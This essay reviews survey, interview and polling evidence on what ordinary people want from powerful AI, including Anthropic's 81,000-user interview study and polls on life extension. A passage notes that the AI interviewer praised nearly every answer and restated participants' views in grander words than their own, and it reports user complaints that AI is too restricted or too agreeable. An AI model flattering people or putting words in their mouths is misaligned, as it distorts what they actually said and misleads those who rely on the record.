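# What Ordinary People Want Powerful AI to Do: Evidence from Surveys, Interviews and Public Deliberation

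## How people are asked what they want from AI

Since the late 2010s, pollsters, academics and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have asked members of the public what they want from AI. Their methods range from a single multiple-choice question to long interviews and organised public discussions. A single respondent often wants several different things from AI.

An office manager whose father is ill might want four kinds of things from AI. She wants it to do her paperwork so that her evenings are free. This is a *wish for oneself*, meaning something a person wants AI to do for her own life. She also wants it to find a cure for her father's disease, which is a *wish for society* because a cure would help everyone with the disease, even though her reason for wanting it is personal. She wants people to keep control of AI. This is a *wish for limits*, a group that also includes wishes to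 slow AI down, restrict it or not build it. When she asks a chatbot about her father's medicines, she wants the truth, including an admission when the chatbot does not know. This is a *wish about conduct*, which concerns how an AI behaves rather than what it should achieve.

Such wishes could matter to the companies that train AI models. Value specification is the job of deciding what a model should aim at and which rules it should follow, then stating this in a form that training can use. In one common method, people compare a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to give more responses of the kind they preferred. In another, the developer writes principles in plain language and trains the model to follow them, often using a second model to judge each response against the principles. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) list guiding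 model behaviour as one use of opinion research. But a poll can help with this only if respondents say what they want, and many published figures on public opinion about AI measure something else.

### Wishes, forecasts, attitudes and values

Surveys can ask people what they expect AI to do separately from how they feel about it. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal did this in *Scary Robots* (2019), a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. They asked those who had heard of AI how likely various statements about it were to come true, and how excited or concerned each one made them. Some 42% thought it likely that AI would strengthen the country's military power, while 17% were excited by the idea. More people were excited by AI medicine that lets people live forever (25%) than thought it likely (19%).

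Questions about general attitudes to AI get vaguer answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group updated until January 2024, includes two American polls on whether AI will do more good than harm. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth University's respondents thought it would, and in April 2023, 49% of those polled by the research group Rethink Priorities did. Opinion did not change that much in three months. The polls probably differed in how easily they let people take a middle position, since half of Monmouth's respondents chose neither good nor harm, compared with a fifth of Rethink Priorities'. The middle can be the largest group, as it was in a British survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, where 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. The office manager could honestly give any of these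 answers, and a developer would learn nothing from it about her evenings or her father.

Other polls ask people to choose between two options. In July 2023 a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, also on AI Impacts' list, found that 79% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI and 21% wanted less. Those shares add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as wanting to keep the rules as they were. A forced choice like this shows which option people lean towards, but not whether they would have asked for either without being prompted.

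Answers also depend on whether the question mentions downsides. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 test in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. If a question about hopes for AI mentions no downsides, people answer as if there were none.

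A value is a standard that a person applies to many parts of life, such as honesty or care for family. It leads to a wish about AI only when combined with a belief about what AI will do. For example, two people may both put family first, but one wants AI in her office because she expects it to get her home by six, while the other wants her employer to keep it out because she thinks she might lose her job.

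### How the question shapes the answer

An open question lets people answer in their own words, and a closed question gives them a list of answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked which issue had mattered most to people's votes, giving some people five choices and others no list. Of those given the list, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those without it. Only 8% of people with the list named something outside the five issues, compared with 43% of people without it.

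Something similar may be happening with AI and medicine. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, asked nearly 52,000 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected hopes and fears from 330 Americans and sorted them into themes. The most frequent hope, advances in social services such as medicine, came up 74 times. The two studies differ too much for a clean comparison, but it seems that many people who would choose "curing disease" from a list don't mention it unprompted.

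People can want something they tick on a list even if they wouldn't have thought of it at that moment. Open questions measure more than eloquence, though some scholars have feared otherwise. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answers them, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the topic. But researchers still decide how to group the answers. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, every theme includes at least ten people, so a wish held by only five isn't listed separately.

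Percentages from questions that ask people to choose three items can't be compared directly with percentages from questions that ask them to rate every item. Anthropic gave its American respondents three choices from a list of 17 hopes, so the average hope could score no higher than 3/17, or about 18%. It also showed them 20 possible harms and asked them to flag every one that concerned them and rate how worried they were, which put no such limit on the average. While 48% chose curing disease and 64% were worried about job loss, these figures don't show that Americans fear losing jobs more than they want cures, and Anthropic itself warns against comparing them. Choosing is the better format for finding priorities, and rating is better for finding how many people care about something at all.

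The wording of a question can also affect whether people wish for something for themselves or for society. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* asked Claude users what AI would do "for you" if they could wave a magic wand, and fewer than one in ten wished for a change to society. Anthropic's national survey asked about hopes for AI in general, and a hope for society ranked first. Because the questions differed, these results don't show that Claude users care less about society than other Americans do. Some people may also overstate their hopes for society to make a good impression. Pew Research Center reports that people overstate their charitable giving when a pollster asks, and the same could happen here.

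People's answers can also depend on which AI they have in mind. The word covers chatbots, face-recognition cameras and machines that have not been built, and someone can want one of these and oppose another. In a 2018 survey on AI Impacts' list, 41% of Americans supported developing AI, but 31% supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Later studies cover *powerful AI*, which matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, or *superintelligence*, which would far exceed any human at nearly all of it.

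The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research that treats AI as a single entity. In the institute's own survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the British research organisation NatCen asked people about specific uses in areas such as policing, health care and finance. This makes the answers much easier to interpret, but they provide little evidence about people's views of systems they have never encountered.

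Few surveys make it easy for people to say they have no view. Only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues drew on offered an "I don't know" option. Some people will give an answer even about things they can't know. In 2022, 12% of respondents told the pollster Ipsos that they knew at least a fair amount about a politician Ipsos had made up.

### Who answers

A probability panel is the best source for statements about a whole population. The pollster picks addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone and invites the people there to join, so it knows each person's chance of being selected. NatCen's panel works this way. Such panels are expensive to build, and only 18% of the 112 studies of opinion on AI that Dreksler and colleagues counted used probability samples.

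Most of the others used opt-in samples, made up of people who volunteer to take surveys online. Pollsters can make an opt-in sample resemble the population by setting quotas for traits such as age, sex and education, and by weighting (counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily). In the same count, 39% of studies made such adjustments and 43% used online samples without adjusting them.

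Weighting corrects a sample's mix of ages and education levels, but not the other differences between people who join survey panels and people of the same age and education who don't. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports the result of a 2021 Pew study that put the same questions to 29,937 Americans across three probability panels and three opt-in samples. Some opt-in respondents also answer carelessly or in bad faith. Dreksler and colleagues cite earlier Pew research in which 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that leaned positive. Such answers hardly affect the estimate for a wish that half the population shares, but they could account for all the apparent support for a wish that 5% seem to share.

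Surveying more people reduces random sampling error, but it does not remove bias caused by differences between panel members and the rest of the population. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Anthropic's national survey, which used the pollster YouGov's online panel with quotas and weights, has a stated margin of 0.6 points, but this covers only random sampling error.

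The magic-wand interviews are even less representative of the public, because the interviewees were users of one product who accepted an invitation to talk about it. Such a sample can show what kinds of wishes people have, how they explain them and which wishes the same person holds together, but not how common a wish is among people who have never used a chatbot. Open calls for comment have the same weakness, since people with strong feelings are the most likely to respond.

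The evidence also comes mostly from the Global North. About 75% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database were put only to people there, and fewer than 10% only to people in the Global South. Tahaei and colleagues found a similar gap in a 2024 review of 44 papers.

### Four hopes and four fears

In an early attempt to classify what people want from AI, Cave and Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes (*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, 2019). *Immortality* is the hope for a much longer and healthier life. *Ease* is freedom from drudgery. *Gratification* is enjoying the time this frees, with AI helping to supply whatever a person desires. *Dominance* is power over others, which protects this way of life.

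Each hope is paired with a fear, and which one comes true depends on whether people stay in control. People who keep extending their lives with machinery may become more machine than human (*inhumanity*). Freedom from work may mean losing one's job (*obsolescence*). If AI satisfies every desire, people may stop needing one another (*alienation*). AI that a nation builds to dominate its enemies may turn against that nation (*uprising*).

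In the companion UK survey, Cave and Dihal worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to turn the eight themes into statements. Respondents came from an online market-research panel, weighted to match the UK population. They saw the statements in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears, and scored each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited and 1 to 3 as concerned, and applies the same cut-offs to a separate likelihood scale.

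| Theme | Statement, in short | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Medicine advances until we could live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Our bodies become more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Computers take on more of our daily tasks | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Machines replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 8% | 51% | 35% |
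| Gratification (hope) | AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Computers become more powerful than us | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried, and each excited less than a third. Cave and colleagues were surprised by the lack of enthusiasm for the perfect friend, which they had written as a wholly positive statement. They suggest that it reminded people of the corresponding fear, that machines will replace human company. This is plausible, and some of the written answers support it.

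The wording of the statements may also explain the results. Pew advises pollsters to ask about one thing at a time, but the immortality statement combined better medicine with living forever. The office manager wants the medicine but may have no interest in living forever, and she can't explain that with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't clearly separate obsolescence from alienation, because both statements dealt with machines replacing human company. And because all eight statements came from stories, they left out some ordinary wishes. None was about poverty or whether an AI should tell the truth.

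On the survey's last question, about 62% of respondents disagreed that they could affect how AI develops. When the researchers asked why, three in ten complained in some form that nobody wanted their opinion, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

All this predates ChatGPT and other chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to write natural-sounding replies. ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, and NatCen (2025) dates people's direct dealings with AI from then. In the earlier survey, a quarter of the people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Voice assistants could already set a timer or play a song in 2019, but most people did not yet have a computer that would draft a letter or keep up a long conversation, so the statements about ease and the perfect friend would call to mind far more capable products today.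 Newer British figures don't cover those statements. In May 2026 Euronews (2026) reported on a survey co-authored by Bobby Duffy of King's College London, in which four in ten respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages in AI, but this general attitude doesn't show whether British people still like the idea of ease or have warmed to the artificial friend.

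## What people want AI to do for them personally

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude about what they wanted from AI. It published results from 80,508 people in 159 countries, who answered in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever done. About nine in ten participants mainly wanted something for themselves.

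### How the interviews worked

Anthropic (2025) first tested its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals. Researchers gave Claude a research goal, some hypotheses and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and their order, and the researchers edited the draft. Claude then interviewed each person by chat for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but improvising follow-up questions. The researchers analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool identified themes and counted how many people raised each one.

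The December interviews had four main questions. The interviewer asked what people had last used a chatbot for and then, in Anthropic's published wording, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Next it asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and finally whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

In two transcripts that participants put online, the interviewer worded the magic-wand question a little differently, asking what the person would choose if AI could help with "anything in your life". The participant in *what the ai*, who writes software and makes small independent games, asked for a partner in 3D modelling. The interviewer then asked, "What's the larger hope or vision behind that?" The participant hoped to work on games far more often, but the art slowed things down.

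Claude also sorted the answers. According to the blog post *Compacting*, which quotes the study's appendix, an algorithm first grouped similar answers, and the team based its categories on those groups. Claude then read each transcript and gave the person one label for what they most wanted. It could give the same person several labels for concerns, and people voiced 2.3 concerns on average. The shares for wishes therefore add up to about 100%, while the shares for concerns add up to nearly 200%.

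### Nine kinds of wish

| Main wish | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks in order to do better and more interesting work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growing as a person or feeling better, with AI as a coach, guide or companion |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and everything there is to remember |
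| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Extra income, investments or a way out of money troubles |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Solving problems such as disease, poverty and climate change |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting a business and making it grow |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Picking up skills and subjects with AI as a personal teacher |
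| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making games, music, films, books or art |

The remaining 1% did not describe a wish.

Better work was the most common single wish. Life management, time freedom and financial independence together come to 34%, and Anthropic groups them as wishes to make room for life. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* says the most common answer was closer to "give me my life back" than to a wish for productivity, which is true only if those three categories are combined. The grouping is reasonable, but someone could just as well put financial independence with entrepreneurship and conclude that people want money.

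Personal transformation is the most mixed category. About 24% of the people in it wanted a partner to think with, 21% wanted support with their mental health, 8% wanted support with their physical health, and 5% wanted a romantic connection with an AI. The category makes up 13.7% of the sample, so about 0.7% of all interviewees, or some 550 people, wanted a romantic connection.

When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said it had. That is much less than fulfilling the vision, although The Next Web calls it a remarkably high fulfilment rate. People whom AI had never helped would also mostly have stopped using it, so few would have been interviewed. The help people described was narrower than what they wished for. The most common kind was faster work, at 32%, while 6% described emotional support. One German wanted AI to clean the windows and empty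 the dishwasher, leaving time for painting and poetry, and complained that so far it was the other way round.

### Why people want to work faster

Many people first asked for help with work but turned out to want something else. When the interviewer asked what automating their email would make possible, they talked about their families. A Colombian office worker said that being more efficient had let her cook with her mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A Japanese freelancer wanted to spend less brain power on clients' problems and have time to read more.

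Claude read these follow-up answers too before choosing a label, which changes how to read the table. The office manager who wants her evenings free might start by asking for help with paperwork. From that answer alone, she would seem to want professional excellence, but her answer to one more question would place her under time freedom.

It is harder to tell whether the follow-up questions uncovered people's real reasons or prompted them to think of good ones. Someone who wants to clear an inbox because a full inbox is annoying may look for a more respectable reason, such as time with family, when asked "what would that open up in your life?" But not everyone responded this way. The participant who published *anthropic research subject #80,508* was asked two follow-ups and kept talking about work, and about wanting to be "the conductor of the symphony" without playing every instrument. The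 family answers also often included details, such as a child to collect from daycare, that people are less likely to make up on the spot.

Whether faster work gives people more free time depends on who benefits. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) returned to the same interviews and found that about a quarter of people had indicated who gained from their higher productivity. Most of them said they gained themselves, but 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. About 80% of senior professionals said they benefited personally, compared with 60% of people early in their careers. A freelance software engineer in France had gained no rest and said you just had to run faster to stay in the same place.

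### Richer and poorer regions

Wishes for professional excellence were common almost everywhere, but other wishes varied with wealth. People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean were more likely than others to want help with a business. They often saw AI as a substitute for the money and staff they couldn't get. An entrepreneur in Uganda said funding is very hard to find outside the US and UK, so the only way into the market was to build technology that works. Learning was the main wish of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and people there talked about teacher shortages and the price of private tuition.

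In North America, Oceania and Western Europe, more people wanted AI to manage their lives. One American health professional, for example, was making decisions that deeply affected other people's lives while caring for dying parents. According to Anthropic, people in wealthier regions want AI to handle the complexity of life, while those in developing regions want it to create opportunity.

East Asia had the highest shares of people wanting personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%). People there often connected money with duty to their families. One Korean wanted money for their parents' retirement, so some of these wishes are only loosely personal.

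These differences are between Claude users, who may be less typical of the population in poor countries than in rich ones. Anthropic suspects that its users tend to be early adopters. North America supplied about 23,000 interviews and Western Europe about 15,000, together nearly half the total, while all of sub-Saharan Africa supplied about 2,000 and Central Asia fewer than 500. The broad contrast between opportunity and life management is probably real, since it appears in several regions on each side, but the figure for any region with few interviews could easily be off by a few percentage points.

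### Hopes and fears in the same person

The magic-wand question was about what AI would do for the person, so it left little room for wishes about how AI should behave or what limits it should have. Those appeared among people's concerns instead. Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%). People also complained about AI's behavior, saying it was too restricted (11.7%) or too agreeable (10.8%). Concerns related to limits included loss of human autonomy (21.9%), weak laws and oversight (14.7%), surveillance (13.1%), malicious use (13.0%) and existential risk, meaning that AI might escape human control or wipe people out (6.7%). The rest were about how AI could affect people's lives: jobs and the economy (22.3%), declining mental skills (16.3%), misinformation (13.6%), loss of meaning and creativity (11.7%), and loneliness or dependence on AI (11.2%). About 11% of people had no concerns.

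Anthropic then looked for people who mentioned both the good and the bad side of the same thing. It picked five such pairs and had Claude check each person's whole interview for either side, so the figure for unreliability below is higher than the 26.7% who raised it when asked about concerns.

| Benefit | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Matching harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
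| Learning | 33% | 30% | Declining mental skills | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Time saved | 50% | 37% | Time gains that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| Earning power | 28% | 19% | Losing work to AI | 18% | 4% |

People who mentioned one side of a pair were more likely than others to mention the other, and the link was strongest for emotional support. Overall, 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit and 12% mentioned a fear of becoming dependent on it. If the two were unrelated, about 2% of people would have mentioned both, but three times as many did, or about 6%. Even with this strong association, roughly two-thirds of the people who valued emotional support did not mention becoming dependent on it.

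The interview could have caused some of this. People had to describe a positive vision and then developments that would go against it, which invites them to name the downside of whatever they have just praised. Anthropic acknowledges this but doubts that it explains everything. It argues that if the order of the questions were to blame, all five pairs should be linked about equally strongly, but people mentioned both sides between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the pair. This isn't a very good reply. People who never think about AI and emotions will mention neither side of that pair, so a link can appear just because some people have the topic on their minds, and it will be stronger for topics that only a few people think about.

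Anthropic's better reply is that people who were excited about emotional support from AI worried more about what would happen if they got it than about somebody taking it away. A graduate student in the United States had begun telling Claude things she couldn't tell her partner, and compared it to an emotional affair.

Benefit and harm also seem more closely linked when people speak from experience. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the study, cites average correlations between the two from the appendix. The correlation was 0.20 in accounts based on experience and 0.07 in accounts of what people only expected, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The essay concludes that people discover AI's harms by using it. That may be right, but people with a lot of experience also have more to say about both benefits and harms.

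Money was the exception, where the link was the weakest of the five. Among people who work for themselves or have a side project, 47% reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of employees of institutions, but the fear of losing work was spread fairly evenly across jobs. The later Anthropic analysis, however, found a closer connection between benefiting from AI and fearing its effects. The more AI had sped up someone's work, the more likely they were to see their own job as under threat, though people whom AI had slowed down were also worried.

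### Weaknesses of the interviews

The sample tilts the results towards satisfied customers. It also leaves out people who use AI only because their employer makes them, since everyone in it had a personal Claude account. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that 67% of people worldwide view AI positively, so that it referred only to interviewees. *Compacting* reports that 112,846 people took part and that Anthropic discarded about 32,000 interviews as spam, jokes or almost empty answers. Most of these were no doubt worthless, but some of the very short answers may have expressed real wishes, perhaps plainer ones than those in long answers.

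Participants also knew that the company interviewing them could build some of what they asked for. The interviewer told them that their answers would help shape how Anthropic thinks about AI in everyday life, and under its privacy notice the company may use the answers to improve its models and services. If people treated the interview partly as a chance to request features, they would be more likely to ask for better planning tools and less likely to ask for an end to poverty. The opening question, about their latest use of a chatbot, would have the same effect because it put an ordinary task in their minds just before the magic wand question.

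Wishes about illness were probably the most underreported. In both published transcripts, the interviewer began by asking people not to share anything private, such as health details. Many people described their illnesses anyway. But the office manager, being polite, might have talked about her paperwork instead of her father.

If she had mentioned both, Claude would still have had to choose one. Giving each person a single label makes the shares easy to read but hides every wish except the main one. A single wish can also fit several categories. The participant who wanted to be a conductor asked for help with research, organising and planning to get to the heart of several side projects, which could count as life management, professional excellence or creative expression. A software engineer in Poland who hoped AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder was placed under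 societal transformation, although the reason was personal.

The appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated", meaning that people checked Claude's labels, but the phrase alone doesn't show how often they agreed with them. Labeling errors could change the order in the middle of the table. Financial independence is ahead of societal transformation by 0.3 percentage points, or about 240 people. If one in fifty of the roughly 15,000 people labeled as wanting professional excellence belonged under societal transformation instead, societal transformation would move ahead of financial independence. But no plausible error rate would put creative expression at the top or make wishes for society the majority of main wishes.

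In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) of Penn State argue that an AI interviewer can collect people's words but can't do qualitative research. They say a human interviewer notices tone and manner and adjusts the interview, while Anthropic Interviewer works from instructions. It also has no life history, and an interviewer's history affects what people choose to tell them. For example, someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more easily with an interviewer who did too. It also can't reflect on how its own assumptions shape the conversation, which good researchers do and report to their readers. Cotter, De and Kumar add that Anthropic did not publish the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions.

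The published transcripts only partly support them. The interviewer was flexible. Late in one conversation, it returned to a passing remark about "ADHD pits" and drew out a useful account of how AI helps the participant to keep going. But it also praised almost every answer and kept restating people's views in grander language than their own. It told the game-maker that they hoped AI would multiply human creativity, and asked whether that was right. The game-maker replied, "Basically, yeah." A trained human interviewer would try not to put words in people's mouths like that. When Claude later reads such a transcript to find out what the person wants, some of the clearest statements in it are ones Claude made as the interviewer.

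Anthropic's researchers were surprised at how openly people talked to an AI interviewer about grief, money and failed relationships, and suggest that people find it easier to be vulnerable when the listener isn't a person. A reader who commented on *What do you want from AI?* was not convinced, because they had run large surveys inside products and received equally intimate answers to ordinary open questions. Randomly assigning people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a text box would be a fairly easy way to settle this.

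*Compacting* raises a different worry, about how the research affects the people who do the listening. In the late 1990s, the World Bank sent teams to 23 countries for a study of poverty called Voices of the Poor. Nearly 400 people worked on it, and some said it changed how they saw their own country. Nobody gets that experience from reading a chart of Claude's labels. This is a loss if the aim is to make a company care about its users, but it has little bearing on whether the finding that 11% of them want more time is accurate.

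### Other evidence on personal wishes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched a regular survey of its users, the Economic Index Survey, and linked the answers to records of how each person used Claude. The last question asked people to "dream big" and describe the economy they hoped AI would have shaped in ten years. Anthropic used a classifier to tag each answer with every theme that applied. Over half the respondents hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, such as careers that still matter or new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their work and leave them more free time. About a third hoped that people would share widely in the economic gains.

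That last figure suggests that many people who ask for help with their own lives also want something for others and will mention it if the question invites it, even though only 9.4% mainly wanted societal transformation. Both studies drew on Claude users, but the one that produced the 9.4% figure asked about "you" and counted one theme per answer, while the other asked about an economy and counted every theme.

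The survey is no more representative than the interviews. The linked sample had about 9,700 people, after Anthropic excluded those with fewer than five recent sessions. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation, women in the sample used Claude differently, handing over fewer whole tasks and going back and forth with it more. If their hopes also differ, the totals barely reflect that because women make up so little of the sample.

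The 1,250 professionals in the earlier trial, who were recruited through online platforms for paid tasks rather than through Claude, had similar wishes. Anthropic reports that people in ordinary jobs wanted to hand over routine work while keeping the tasks that define their profession. A pastor wanted less administration and more time with people. All 125 writers, artists and other creative workers wanted to stay in control of what they made, although many admitted they sometimes let AI make the decisions. One artist described the split as 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

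People in the trial also described their use of AI differently from what Claude's records show. About 65% said they mainly work with AI, and 35% said it mainly does tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, the split was about even, at 47% and 49%. This doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the groups were different people and some may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. But a company that relied on the records alone would conclude that people want to delegate more than they say they do.

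All these people were already using AI. There is less evidence about the wider public, but two surveys suggest that few people want an artificial companion. In Anthropic's national survey of Americans, therapy and reducing loneliness ranked lowest among people's hopes for AI. The earlier British survey by Cave and colleagues, which was not run by an AI company, also found little enthusiasm for AI as a perfect friend.

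## Longer life, human enhancement and freedom from work

Most of the wishes that Claude users described to Anthropic were for improvements to a life much like the one they already have, such as better work, more free time or more money. Powerful AI might make much larger changes possible. If it sped up medical research enough, people might stop ageing, and if machines did nearly all the work, nobody would need a job. The few pollsters who ask about these changes get answers that seem to contradict each other. In one American survey, four in five people wanted to live to at least 120, but in another, most people said they would turn down a treatment that would let them live that long.

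### Living forever

The blogger leogao (2026) paid a polling service to question Americans and published the answers in *My hobby*. The first question, from early 2025, was whether people would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time if they got bored. Of those polled, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% weren't sure. The blogger had expected the idea to be deeply unpopular.

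The respondents came from an online panel, and the polling service weighted their answers to match the census. Between about 200 and 500 people answered each question, which gives a margin of error of 4 to 7 percentage points from random sampling alone. Under the service's terms, customers may not name it alongside their results, so readers can't look up how it recruits people. The service also vets questions, and it objected to a clause telling people they could die at any time, so the published wording uses a milder promise that they could change their minds.

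Respondents could also explain their answers in their own words. One wanted to watch their grandchildren grow up, another wanted to visit every country, and a third would play "with my dog Jersey". A fourth looked forward to never mourning a relative again, although the question was only about the respondent's own immortality. Those with doubts mentioned overpopulation, boredom, God's plan and the risk that only the very rich would benefit.

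Because people raised overpopulation and inequality so often, leogao ran another version that told respondents to assume both problems had gone away. The answers hardly changed, and leogao guesses that people dislike the general feel of the idea more than any specific consequence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 14% had originally said no. Even if the new wording had changed half of those answers to yes, the share saying yes would have risen by only 7 points, about the margin of error for the smallest samples. Also, one extra person living forever wouldn't overcrowd the planet, so people thinking only of themselves had little reason to care about the new assumption.

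Support was lower when leogao asked whether developing technology to greatly extend healthy, youthful life should be "a top priority for humanity". 35% said yes, 35% said no and 30% weren't sure. But people can want something for themselves without thinking it should come before most other things. The office manager might want to stay young forever and still put a cure for her father's disease first. Curing disease was also the top hope for AI in Anthropic's national survey.

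Research on ageing gets more support when people don't have to weigh it against other uses of public money. In a poll of 755 registered voters published by A4LI (2025), a longevity advocacy group, 80% supported research into treating cellular ageing. However, the question began with the claim that leading scientists had identified ageing as the root cause of nine of the ten leading causes of death, and few people would object to the research after hearing that. In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), 62% of 1,000 American adults thought governments shouldn't fund longevity research until everyone is guaranteed basic health care.

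### Health, youth and a way out

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) is the best-known study of whether people want much longer lives. Pew first ran two pilot studies, with more than 500 telephone interviews about what came to mind when people imagined living decades longer. It used the answers to write more specific questions for a representative phone survey of 2,012 Americans. Asked about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, 56% said they wouldn't want them, but 68% thought most other people would. Perhaps some respondents wanted the treatments too but felt it was greedy to say so.

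Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, argue that people turn down a longer life because they imagine more years of frailty. They asked 1,000 people whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. Each person answered for three cases: staying youthful in both mind and body, only in mind, and only in body. About 65% chose 85 when only one would stay youthful, but 80% chose 120 or more when both would, including 42% who wanted to live indefinitely.

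That comparison exaggerates the effect of promising good health. A young mind in a failing body is probably worse than what people imagine when a pollster doesn't mention health, and seeing the three cases together encourages people to answer them differently. Donner and colleagues also ran a simpler test with 1,500 people. When promised good health, 74% wanted to reach 120, compared with 57% without that promise. The difference is substantial but much smaller than the "order of magnitude" in the paper's abstract.

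Other researchers have asked about less attractive forms of living forever. YouGov's *Life Expectancy* (2022) asked 1,000 Americans whether they wanted to live forever, without promising health or youth. *Who wants to live forever?* (Barnett and Helphrey, 2021) asked 911 adults whether they would take a treatment that stopped ageing, and at what age they would want to stay. Overall, 33% said yes, 42% said no and 25% were unsure, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill* (2021).

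Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever (*Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*). About 65% chose the range from 60 to 90 years.

| Survey | What the question promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *My hobby*, US | Perfect health, youth and a chance to change one's mind | 66% would live forever, 14% would not |
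| Donner and colleagues, simpler test | Good health | 74% want to reach 120 or more |
| Donner and colleagues, simpler test | Nothing about health | 57% want to reach 120 or more |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, Singapore | Lasting physical and mental health | About 8% want to live beyond 120 |
| Barnett and Helphrey, US | A treatment that stops ageing | 33% would take it, 42% would not |
| Pew Research Center, US | Slower ageing | 38% would want treatment to reach 120, 56% would not |
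| YouGov, US | Nothing | 27% would live forever, 51% would not |

The American results mostly show that people want a longer life if it is a good one. In McKeever's survey, 61% would pause their biological age if they could, but 64% would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. In a YouGov poll, only 13% would accept living forever in extreme poverty, and only 18% would accept it without human contact.

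Support was 27% for YouGov's bare question and 66% for leogao's, but leogao added health, youth and the option to die together, so it is hard to tell which promise matters most. The option to die could matter a great deal, since a life that can never end might frighten people who would enjoy a few extra centuries, but none of these studies tested it separately. The available answers also make a difference. Donner and colleagues let people choose to live to 120 or 150, so someone who would have said yes to leogao's question could pick 150 and not count as wanting to live forever.

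Singapore doesn't fit the pattern, because respondents there mostly wanted an ordinary lifespan even with a guarantee of health. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that culture is part of the reason, and cite earlier research in which people in Hong Kong and Taiwan tended to want shorter lives than Americans and Germans. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, who on average wanted to live to 77, less than the country's life expectancy for either sex. But survey methods may explain some of the difference between Singapore and the other studies. Donner and colleagues used online services, as did leogao, while the Singapore team sent research assistants to 9,781 addresses. People who answer online surveys may be keener on futuristic technology than people approached at home.

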